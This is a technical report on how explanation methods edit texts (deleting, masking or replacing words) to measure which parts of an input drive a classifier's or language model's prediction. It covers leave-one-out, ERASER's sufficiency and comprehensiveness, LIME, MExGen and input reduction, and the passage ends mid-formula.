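# Which edits to a text may an explanation method make? Deletion, masking, replacement and their constraints

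## How editing a text can explain a prediction

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" to a film review or "personal attack" to a comment. A language model takes in text and produces more text. Most such systems are now large neural networks, and inspecting the numbers inside one rarely reveals why a given text led to a given output. In many explanation methods, an investigator therefore changes the text, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. If removing the word "superb" greatly lowers the classifier's confidence that a review is positive, the investigator has some reason to think that the word mattered.

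Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms people can understand. Editing methods mostly address the narrower question of why a particular input led to a particular output. Given a model f and an original text x, the method builds an edited text x′ and measures the distance between the predictions f(x) and f(x′). One example in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) is a question about the first US president with the words "Hint: B". If the model's answer changes when the hint is removed, the hint influenced the original answer.

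Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model's confidence in a label is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to that label. The training distribution is the population of texts that the developers drew training examples from, and a text unlike those is out-of-distribution. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text; it is low when the model gives each successive token a high probability. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers edit chains of thought as well as inputs, and *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) treats the two kinds of edit separately.

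### Leaving out one word

The simplest edit deletes a single word. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film review sentences and scored each word by how much its absence changed the model's log-likelihood for the correct label. Some words, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores because the model did better without them.

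Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give the formula for what the field calls leave-one-out importance:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here y is the label the model originally chose, so the score explains the prediction even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues' version uses the correct label instead, which helps to diagnose errors. A positive score means that removing the word lowered the model's confidence in y.

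Leave-one-out needs n further runs of the model for a text of n words, which takes a lot of compute for long prompts, but it is still used. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all n values with a number of runs that depends on the tolerated error, not the prompt's length, provided that the model meets a stability condition. Generated answers have no label, so the formula needs a substitute for confidence. AttriBoT, a method described in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), uses the log-probability of the whole response and scores a passage by how far this log-probability drops when the passage is removed from the context.

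Suppose a classifier labels the review "A slow start, but a superb and moving film" as either "positive" or "negative". All the confidences in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

| Text given to the classifier | Confidence in "positive" | Fall from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A slow start, but a superb and moving film. | 0.95 | (original) |
| A start, but a superb and moving film. | 0.98 | −0.03 |
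| A slow start, but a and moving film. | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| A slow start, but a superb and film. | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| A slow start, but a and film. | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| superb moving | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| (empty text) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| A slow start, but a (blank) and (blank) film. | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| A slow start, but a dull and lifeless film. | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Leave-one-out gives "superb" a score of 0.04 and "moving" 0.02, so neither word seems important. But deleting both lowers confidence by 0.35, because either word alone is enough to keep confidence high. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that word-by-word importance scores assume linearity, meaning that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. That assumption fails here, which is one reason to edit groups of words.

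### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and faithfulness

The part of the input that a method selects as its explanation is the rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting snippets, proposed two scores for a rationale r that have since become standard:

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)

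For the rationale "superb, moving", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when those words were removed. A negative value would mean that its confidence rose without the supposed reasons for the prediction. A low sufficiency score is also good, since it means the two words alone preserve nearly all of the confidence.

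Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse that sign. They define sufficiency as 1 − max(0, f(y | x) − f(y | r alone)), so higher is better, and the same rationale scores 0.97. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will mistake the best method in a results table for the worst. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, state that lower sufficiency is better but write their search objective as maximising it, presumably by mistake.

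Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also depend on what the model predicts for an empty text. Carton and colleagues trained a classifier to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, and it outputs "no attack" for an empty text. For the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." the human annotators reasonably highlighted nothing. This empty rationale scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0.0 for comprehensiveness. The high sufficiency score reflects the model's default prediction, not the quality of the explanation. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both scores by the fall in confidence between the full text and the empty text. In the invented example that fall is 0.45, so a comprehensiveness of 0.35 becomes 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78.

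These scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions by showing which answers to trust, but they would not show what drove any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg think it is futile to demand perfect faithfulness, since an explanation always simplifies, and would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

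DeYoung and colleagues' results show that a method can score higher than another on agreement with people but lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, they ranked words by attention weights (numbers inside the network that govern how much each word feeds into the processing of the others) and by LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the text. The attention ranking agreed better with the human highlights, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure where higher is better. But removing LIME's words affected the predictions more, with an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random ranking. These results are decent evidence that agreement with people is a poor stand-in for faithfulness, but weaker evidence that LIME is the more faithful method, because both LIME and the test alter the text.

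### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, provide the most useful map of this territory. They examine 26 existing explanation methods, for images and tables of data as well as text, and find that three choices fix each of them:

1. how the method removes features (words, pixels, columns in a table);
2. which behaviour of the model it measures, such as the probability of one label or the size of the model's error;
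3. how it summarises each feature's influence, for instance by removing features one at a time, or by averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the others (the Shapley value).

The three choices are independent of one another, and a designer must make all three to specify a method. Leave-one-out on the film review edits by deletion, measures the probability of "positive" and makes one removal at a time.

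Of the three choices, the rest of this report concerns how to remove features. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter version of the work, points out that most models need all their features to make a prediction, so something has to stand in for a removed one. A text classifier will accept a shorter sentence with nothing put in place of the deleted words, but it then responds to what the new sentence contains, including a gap like "a and film" that no reviewer would write.

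The way a test removes pixels can decide which explanation scores higher, as Covert and colleagues found with images of handwritten digits. They deleted the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how badly the model then did, so a higher score is better. They compared two explanations that differed only in their removal rule. One set missing pixels to zero. The other used a surrogate, a second model trained to imitate the first when parts of the image are missing. When the test also set deleted pixels to zero, the zero-based explanation scored 10.29 and the surrogate-based one 4.44. When the test used the surrogate, they scored 0.47 and 3.15. A seemingly neutral test can thus favor an explanation that shares its removal rule. The rules may still differ in quality, because the surrogate-based explanation also scored higher, by 3.73 to 0.69, in a further test that matched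 neither explanation's procedure and used a separate model trained on incomplete images.

### Important compared with what?

Hase and colleagues argue that a feature can be called important only relative to another input in which that feature is different. In their notation, a function named Replace determines this other input. It may delete words or replace them with a mask symbol, a blank vector or different words.

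The last rows of the table show that the measured importance of "superb and moving" to the invented classifier depends on the edit. It is 0.35 when the phrase is deleted, 0.23 when it is replaced with blanks, and 0.92 when it is replaced with "dull and lifeless". These values differ because each measures the effect of a different edit, not because some are mismeasured. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which mostly replaces segments of a prompt with underscores, notes that the underscores indicate to the model that text is hidden there, which a deletion does not do. Substituting "dull and lifeless" removes praise and adds criticism, so the 0.92 measures both effects together.

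The set of edits that a method allows, its admissible edits, is part of what its explanations mean. A claim that certain words mattered is incomplete without the text used for comparison. *Compared to What?* (2026) likens the choice of reference edit to the choice of a control condition in an experiment. By default, it uses a paraphrase of the prompt as a kind of placebo, with about as many tokens changed as in the edit under study. The analogy seems right, and it suggests that the choice should be justified by the hypothesis being tested. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a drug works at all needs a different control from one who wants to know whether it works better than an older drug.

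### What suffices, what is needed, what would change the answer

For text there are at least three hypotheses an investigator might have in mind, and the word "important" covers them all.

One claim is that part of the text is enough by itself. The matching edit keeps that part and discards the rest. In the example, "superb" alone gets 0.90, so it suffices by most standards, but how strict to be is a separate choice. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026), which looks for the smallest sufficient set of reasoning steps, distinguishes keeping the same final answer from keeping the model's full probability distribution within a set tolerance. The second standard is harder to meet and will often require more steps.

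Another hypothesis is that the model needs the part in question. To test this, the edit removes the part and keeps the rest, as comprehensiveness does; Carton and colleagues treat "comprehensiveness" and "necessity" as the same thing. In the example, "superb" is sufficient but not necessary, because "moving" is enough for the classifier to make the same prediction. A word can also be necessary but not sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a perfect hate speech detector applied to "I hate women". The word "women" should be far from sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful, but fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. A single importance score for "women" would not show this difference. Balkır and colleagues therefore compute one score for how often the prediction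 changes when the word is replaced, and another for how often it stays the same when other words are replaced and this one is kept.

Their sufficiency differs somewhat from DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency, which removes the other words instead of varying them. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) formally defines a factor's sufficiency as the probability of the outcome given that the factor is present, and its necessity as the probability that the factor is present given the outcome. Both are probabilities over a chosen population of inputs. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also defines both notions relative to a reference distribution. The same word in the same sentence, under the same model, can therefore change from necessary to unnecessary when the population changes.

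The remaining hypothesis is about what would have made the model answer differently. Li and colleagues searched for the fewest words whose removal flips a classifier's decision, which is close to testing which words are necessary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) links the two more closely by measuring a feature's necessity as how often changing that feature alone flips the output. But testing what is necessary may not show what would change the answer. Deleting both words of praise from the review lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.35, to 0.60, but it still chose "positive". Only new words, "dull and lifeless", produced "negative". Covert and colleagues describe removal as a subtractive counterfactual, the kind of reasoning that John Stuart Mill called the method of difference, in which one removes a circumstance to see whether the effect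 disappears too. Removing the praise can show that it contributed to the prediction, but removal alone may never produce a text that the classifier labels "negative".

Testing each hypothesis also carries a different risk. Testing which words are sufficient means removing most of the text, such as seven of nine words to leave only "superb moving", so the model receives input that nobody would write. Testing which words are necessary keeps most of the sentence but can miss a word if another word has the same effect. Adding words to change the answer introduces causes that were not in the original text.

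## Deleting and masking words

Researchers mainly use four operations to remove a word from a model's input. They differ in what the model receives in the word's place.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers, and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. Its attention layers then let each position use information from other positions. An investigator can therefore change the text, the embeddings or the attention. In the example below, the investigator removes "not" from the sentence "The film was not bad".

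### Four ways to remove a word

Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves "The film was bad". "Bad" moves from fifth position to fourth, and nothing in the input shows that a word is missing. Deletion assumes that the shorter text is the original minus one word's contribution. This is roughly true when "a superb film" becomes "a film", but not here, where the shorter text is a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. The practical advantage of deletion is that it needs no access to the model's internals, so it works even on models that companies offer only as a service that takes in text and returns text.

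Replacing a word with a mask symbol keeps the other words in their original positions. In "The film was [MASK] bad", for example, "bad" is still the fifth word. BERT and RoBERTa, models from 2018 and 2019 that developers adapt into classifiers, originally learned language by predicting masked words, so they treat the symbol as a sign that a word is missing. But the labelled examples later used to train the classifier usually contain no masks, so it never learns what a mask implies about the label. Masking with a symbol therefore assumes that the model treats the gap as neutral and doesn't predict the missing word and base its classification on that prediction. Most chatbots have no mask symbol, so investigators use underscores or similar placeholders.

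A zero embedding also preserves the positions, but it replaces the word's list of numbers with zeros, which no real word has as its embedding. Using it assumes that zeros carry no information for the network. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect this, because the network applies the same weights to zeros as to any other embedding.

The remaining operation leaves the word in the input but blocks attention to it, so that no other position can use it. Hase and colleagues do this by setting the word's attention to zero and rescaling the attention on the other words so that it again sums to 1. The other words keep their positions, so if the fourth word is blocked, the model in effect processes words one, two, three and five. Blocked positions also occur in ordinary use of transformers, because developers pad short texts to a common length and block the padding, but padding normally sits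 at an end of the text, not between "was" and "bad". Using this operation therefore means assuming that a gap in the numbering does no harm. Like the zero embedding, it requires access to the model's internals.

### "Not bad" under deletion and masking

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence a 0.80 probability of being positive. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Removed from "The film was not bad" | Confidence in "positive" after deletion | Confidence in "positive" after masking |
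|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "not" | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "bad" | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out importance is 0.75 for "not" and 0.35 for "bad" under deletion, but 0.45 and 0.60 under masking, so the ranking reverses. Deleting "not" leaves "The film was bad", which is clearly negative. Masking it leaves "The film was (blank) bad", where the blank could stand for "not" or "very", so the invented classifier is less certain. Masking "bad" leaves "The film was not (blank)", which resembles many complaints that a film was not good or not worth seeing.

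Neither ranking is wrong, as with the different scores for "superb and moving". The deletion score compares the sentence with its opposite, while the masking score compares it with a sentence whose missing word the model may partly infer.

### LIME: many random deletions and a linear fit

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2016, removes random groups of words and estimates each word's effect from all the results together. With its default settings for text, LIME works as follows.

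1. LIME lists the d words of the text and describes any edited copy by d digits, with 1 for a word that is present and 0 for a word that is absent.
2. To make a copy, it draws a number between 1 and d at random and deletes that many words from random places. It typically makes hundreds or thousands of copies.
3. It runs the model on each copy and records the probability of the label that the model gave to the original text.
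4. It gives each copy a weight that falls exponentially as the copy becomes less similar to the original. The similarity measure is the cosine between the two rows of digits, which for a copy with k of the d words left works out at √(k/d).
5. It fits a linear model to these results, and the coefficients of that model are the explanation.

The fit chooses a constant w₀ and a coefficient for each word, collected in w, to minimise

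Σ πᵢ (w₀ + w·zᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + penalty

where zᵢ is the row of digits for copy i, f(xᵢ) is the model's output on that copy, πᵢ is the copy's weight, and the penalty discourages large coefficients.

Step 2 produces many badly damaged copies. For a nine-word review, the average copy loses five words, and one copy in nine loses all of them. The weights in step 4 reduce the influence of the worst copies, but the linear fit still uses them. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes this as a basic flaw in the method and fills the gaps with likely words instead.

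The linear model also assumes that each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, but the effect of "not" depends on the other words. This example keeps "The film was" fixed, uses the four texts in the deletion column above, and ignores the penalty. With equal weights, the fit gives "not" 0.35 and "bad" −0.05. If the original has weight 1, the two texts with one word missing have weight 0.5, and the text with both missing has weight 0.1, "not" gets 0.59 and "bad" gets 0.19. The score for "bad" changes from slightly negative to positive, although the classifier and the edits are the same. With the same unequal weights, the masking column gives 0.30 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", so switching from deletion to masking also reverses LIME's ranking of the two words.

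KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model as LIME but chooses weights that make the coefficients equal to Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) explains that these weights concentrate the samples on texts with very few or very many parts removed, where a single part's effect is easiest to see. An accurate estimate can still take thousands of model runs for one input.

Hase and colleagues compared LIME with a simple random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring set. Each method used about 1,000 runs of the model. In the main results, on five datasets with two kinds of training, random search had better sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, where it beat random search on three of the five datasets for ordinarily trained models. The comparison favours random search because it directly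 optimises the score being measured, while LIME ranks words individually. Even so, LIME did poorly as a way to find a small set of words that preserves a prediction. Its explanations also vary from run to run because it samples randomly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions this known weakness alongside LIME's main advantage, which is that it works on any model and needs less computation than exact Shapley values.

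### The 2021 comparison of five replacement functions

Hase and colleagues removed the same words in different ways to see which way lowered a model's accuracy least. They compared the four operations above and a fifth, which averages the model's predictions over words that another model predicts are likely in the gap. They used two datasets: SNLI, where the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. For each dataset, they trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random starting points, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy.

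Removing evidence lowers accuracy, but all five functions were meant to remove words chosen in the same random way, so Hase and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between them to how unfamiliar each kind of edited text is to the model. Blocking attention and inserting the mask symbol reduced accuracy least. The better of these two beat the third-best function by up to 1.61 points for BERT on SNLI, 5.48 for RoBERTa on SNLI, 2.42 for BERT on SST-2 and 4.72 for RoBERTa on SST-2. Deletion trailed attention blocking by up to 4.72 points for RoBERTa on SST-2. Zero embeddings trailed the mask symbol by up to 10.45 points for BERT on SST-2, and averaging over likely words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best function. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the mask symbol or attention blocking for models trained only on intact texts. The differences almost vanished when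 they also trained the models on texts with words removed.

The low score for averaging may be unreliable. For the other four functions, Hase and colleagues drew ten random sets of words to remove from each text and took the majority prediction. Averaging was so slow that they drew only one set, so there was no majority vote to smooth out a bad draw. The main result may also have another explanation. Masks and blocked attention preserve the positions of the remaining words, which deletion does not, so the model may do better with them because it has more information, not because the input is more like normal text. That would still be a reason to prefer them for some purposes.

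This ranking is dated. It comes from models with little more than 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained with the mask symbol, which gave it an advantage. For a generative model behind a text-only service, the two top-ranked methods are usually unavailable, which leaves deletion, visible placeholders and substitute words. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that filling gaps with words from BERT had no measurable benefit over leaving an empty string. This is some evidence that plain deletion is less of a handicap for generative models, but the paper mentions it only briefly, as an exploratory result.

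Newer models also seem less sensitive to missing words. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed leave-one-out explanations by deletion for BERT, RoBERTa and four generative models from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then added noise to each text and checked whether the top-ranked word changed. When they deleted up to 20% of the words, the top word changed in 83.4% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and in 19.8% for the generative models. Averaged over all kinds of noise, the rates were 47.0% and 12.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the lowest, at 8.3%. In a small comparison on BERT with 180 film-review cases, the top word changed 74.4% of the time with LIME and 58.9% with leave-one-out.

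A stable explanation may still be unfaithful. If a large model is almost certain of its label whichever word is missing, all the words score close to zero. Zhang and colleagues break exact ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost word, so the same uninformative word could be chosen before and after the noise. They checked that the gap persists when the predicted label stays the same, but that does not rule out this possibility. They also did not compare replacement functions. Their results suggest that deletion is more usable on generative models than the 2021 test would indicate, but they do not show that it is the best choice.

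### Words, phrases or sentences

All of these operations remove some unit of text, traditionally a single word. *CafGa* argues that testing every word of a long text takes too much computation and that some meanings span several words, so its tool lets users choose their own segments.

The meaning of "not bad" depends on both words together. If an investigator treats the phrase as one unit, the invented classifier's confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.50 under both deletion and masking, so the two edits no longer disagree. However, the investigator no longer learns how the two words work together. The agreement is also partly luck, since a real classifier might respond differently to "The film was" and to the same words followed by two masks.

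Grammar can guide the choice of which words to delete or mask together. A constituent is a group of words that functions as a unit in a sentence, such as "a superb and moving film". A dependency parse links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, as "superb" depends on "film". *SyntaxShap*, by Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, uses a dependency parse to limit which combinations of words a Shapley-style method may test. The parse restricts the edits themselves, because the method never runs the model on a combination that the parse forbids.

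Hwang, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Explaining Black-Box Language Models*, build grammar into the selection less strictly. They train a separate selector to pick a small, informative subset of words, so explaining a new text takes one pass and no search. The selector learns by trial and error from the black-box model's outputs, and a graph of linguistic knowledge steers it towards words that belong together. They report that the chosen subsets are more informative than those of earlier methods and better match linguistically salient cues. The first result bears on faithfulness, but the second bears mainly on plausibility, because a model may well rely on a scattered set of words that no linguist would group.

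In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing prompts to large models into sentences rather than tokens, because a single token is ambiguous out of context and a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. Removing a sentence also usually leaves the text grammatical, which removing a word often does not. But a sentence can contain both a relevant fact and an irrelevant one, and a sentence that begins with "She" may lose its meaning if the one before it is removed.

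Generative models raise a further difficulty because the words a model has already written become inputs to its next prediction (Nguyen, 2026, *The Attribution Contract*). An investigator who deletes a sentence from the prompt must therefore decide whether to keep the original answer and recompute its probability, or let the model write a new one. If the original answer is kept, its early words can make the later ones more probable. For example, after "She was born and raised in", a city is a likely continuation even without the deleted sentence.

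### MExGen: from paragraphs down to words

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use units of different sizes. Their method, MExGen, is for long inputs, such as a news article that a model has summarised. It first splits the text into large units, such as sentences, and scores them by dropping units one at a time or in small groups. It then splits only the highest-scoring units into phrases or words and scores the resulting mixture again. A unit is split if it is among the top k and its score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, reaches a set threshold.

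For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, word-by-word leave-one-out needs 800 runs of the model on edited text. Scoring the 40 sentences first, then splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into their 60 words and scoring those words along with the other 37 sentences, needs 40 + 97 = 137 runs.

MExGen finds phrases with a dependency parse. It starts at the sentence's main word and examines each branch of the tree. If a branch is short enough, the method makes it a phrase; otherwise, it divides the branch further. A second pass merges fragments, for instance by reuniting the parts of a noun phrase or attaching "to" to "the store".

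When MExGen has access to the model's probabilities, it scores the original response much as AttriBoT does, but averages the log-probability over the tokens. Without such access, it has the model write a new response and measures how similar that is to the original. Nguyen's point makes it necessary to distinguish these two choices.

C-LIME, one of MExGen's scoring methods, changes LIME in two ways. It uses only about five or ten edited copies per unit, and it limits how many units may be missing at once, so that the copies stay close to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with an existing implementation of LIME for generated text, using the same units and giving LIME at least as many runs. On news summaries by a small model called DistilBART, removing the units that C-LIME ranked highest had clearly more effect on the response than removing those that LIME ranked highest.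 The comparison covers only one model and one dataset, but it is unusually well controlled, and it favours the narrower set of edits.

In a broader comparison, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the score of the original response fell (higher is better). For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about Wikipedia passages, C-LIME scored 56.4, leave-one-out 54.9 and PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method that scores spans of tokens, 38.5. PartitionSHAP scored highest on one of the eight combinations of model and dataset, by 33.2 to 32.1. The test drops text as MExGen does, so it may favor MExGen in the way Covert and colleagues found with images. Still, leave-one-out came close to C-LIME throughout, which suggests that sensible units matter at least as much as a sophisticated scoring rule.

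With the coarse-to-fine strategy, MExGen may never examine the words of two sentences that state the same fact, because both sentences may score low, as "superb" and "moving" did. Removing pairs of sentences can reveal the problem if one of the random copies happens to lack both.

### Simple safeguards

Researchers forbid some edits because they destroy too much of the text. When Zhang and colleagues add noise to a text, they require at least one content word to remain, and they leave the fixed part of the prompt unchanged. They apply these rules to the noise and not to the leave-one-out deletions, but both rules make sense for explanations too. When a text has no content words, the model mostly gives its default answer. And if an edit removes the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative", the model may stop producing labels, and its output then provides no information about the review.

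Similarly, when a dataset pairs a document with a question or claim, Hase and colleagues remove words only from the document, because the question or claim defines the task. MExGen lets the user exempt punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text).

These safeguards are easy to apply and worth adopting by default, but they are weak. A single remaining content word satisfies Zhang and colleagues' rule, so the rule would hardly restrain a method that keeps deleting words while the prediction stays the same. Protecting the frame also hides any influence the frame has. If an instruction's wording pushes a model towards "positive", an explanation that may edit only the review will never reveal it. A developer who suspects this should make the instruction editable and protect the review instead.

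### When the model already knows the answer

Even a harmless-looking deletion can mislead when a generative model learned the relevant fact in training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate MExGen with the question "Where was Beyoncé born?" and a short biography. When the sentence that mentions Houston is deleted, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, so the sentence gets a high score. But many language models could name Houston without the biography, so deleting the sentence might not change their answer.

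Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a model gives "Houston" a probability of 0.95 with the sentence and 0.90 without it, but 0.95 and 0.02 for a private citizen with an identical biography. Deleting the source lowers the probability by 0.05 in the first case and 0.93 in the second, although the model may have processed both biographies in exactly the same way. In the first case, as with "superb" and "moving" in the film review, either of two causes is enough, but one of them is in the model's weights, where no edit to the prompt can delete it. A small drop therefore shows that the model could make the prediction without the source, not that it didn't use the source when it was there.

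The same problem arises with images. A model may answer a question from what is usually true and barely use the picture, so *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* divides the credit for an answer between the words of the question and the parts of the picture.

An instruction in the protected frame to answer only from the supplied text can make a model reply "not in the context" once the source is removed, even about a fact it learned in training. This raises the source's score without any change in what the model has learned. An investigator can test whether a model follows a source by using invented people, whom the model can't have learned about, or by changing "Houston" to "Dallas" in the biography and checking which city the model names.

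## Removing words until only nonsense is left

A method that looks for a small sufficient text has to delete many words one at a time, so it tests each word in a text that earlier deletions have changed. When Feng and colleagues did this in 2018, they were often left with one or two words that meant nothing to people, although the model's answer had not changed.

### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction.

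1. Run the model on the full text and record its prediction.
2. Compute the leave-one-out importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is unchanged, return to step 2. If it has changed, put the last word back and stop.

A word has negative importance if removing it makes the model more confident, as with "slow" in the film review. The procedure removes any such words first, so the high confidence at the end is partly a result of the search.

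Step 2 is slow when done exhaustively, because reducing a ten-word question to nothing takes 55 runs. Feng and colleagues instead use the gradient, which measures how fast the confidence changes as the numbers in a word's embedding change. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding approximates the importance of every word at once, and in their experiments this gave the same words as the exhaustive version.

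Always deleting the least important word can leave a longer text than a different order of deletions would. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which follows several orders in parallel by trying the k least important words at each step. They capped k at 5 and reduced it as the text shrank, using k = max(1, min(5, L − 3)) for a text of L words, so a six-word question gets three candidates and a four-word question gets one.

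They tested three tasks with a separate model for each. In SQuAD, the model reads a paragraph and a question and selects part of the paragraph as its answer. In SNLI, it compares two sentences, and in VQA, it answers a question about an image. They removed words only from the question or, in SNLI, from the second sentence. The remaining text averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA.

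### Tesla's money and the Broncos' practice

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV gives Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

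A second example shows the intermediate steps. In its paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State before the Super Bowl and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model has separate confidences for where its answer starts and where it ends.

| Question | Next word to go | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 |
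| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40, 0.50 |

Removing "Broncos" in the first step makes the question unanswerable, because nobody can tell which team it is about. The model still answers "Stanford University" with about the same confidence, which falls sharply only when "Where" is removed. Perhaps the model picks a place mentioned near the word "practiced", which would be enough to find Stanford without the team's name. If so, the sequence of deletions is more informative than the words left at the end.

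In an SNLI example, input reduction leaves a meaningful word that calls for a different label. The first sentence describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The second, "Two man is dancing on the street", contradicts it, and the model predicted "contradiction". Input reduction cut the second sentence to "dancing", which the first sentence plainly supports, but the model still predicted "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.706.

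These results are puzzling because leave-one-out, the measure that guides the deletions, usually highlights sensible words. They arise partly because a word's importance changes as its neighbours are deleted. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, found the same instability when they deleted tokens one at a time from the written reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model. Rankings computed on the full text predicted later deletions much worse than rankings recomputed as tokens were removed.

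### Can people answer from what is left?

For each task, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers answered from the original inputs and another from the reduced ones. Workers also saw each reduced input beside a version of the same length made by deleting random words, and chose the one they preferred. The SQuAD accuracies below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

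| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The model's accuracy on these reduced inputs is 100% by construction. People did far worse, and on SQuAD and SNLI they chose the reduced version over the random one only about half the time. Their accuracy did not drop on the neutral SNLI cases, presumably because "neutral" means that the first sentence doesn't determine whether the second is true, which is also a reasonable answer for a fragment.

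A remnant such as "did" is a degenerate solution. It meets the formal criterion, an unchanged answer, but says nothing about why the model gave that answer. (A fragment that simply states the answer is degenerate in another way.)

### Teaching the model to be less sure

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer on real examples, but not for having low confidence on nonsensical ones. Stopping training earlier didn't help, since they got similar results when they repeated the reduction on versions of the SQuAD model saved throughout training.

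They then trained the models further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

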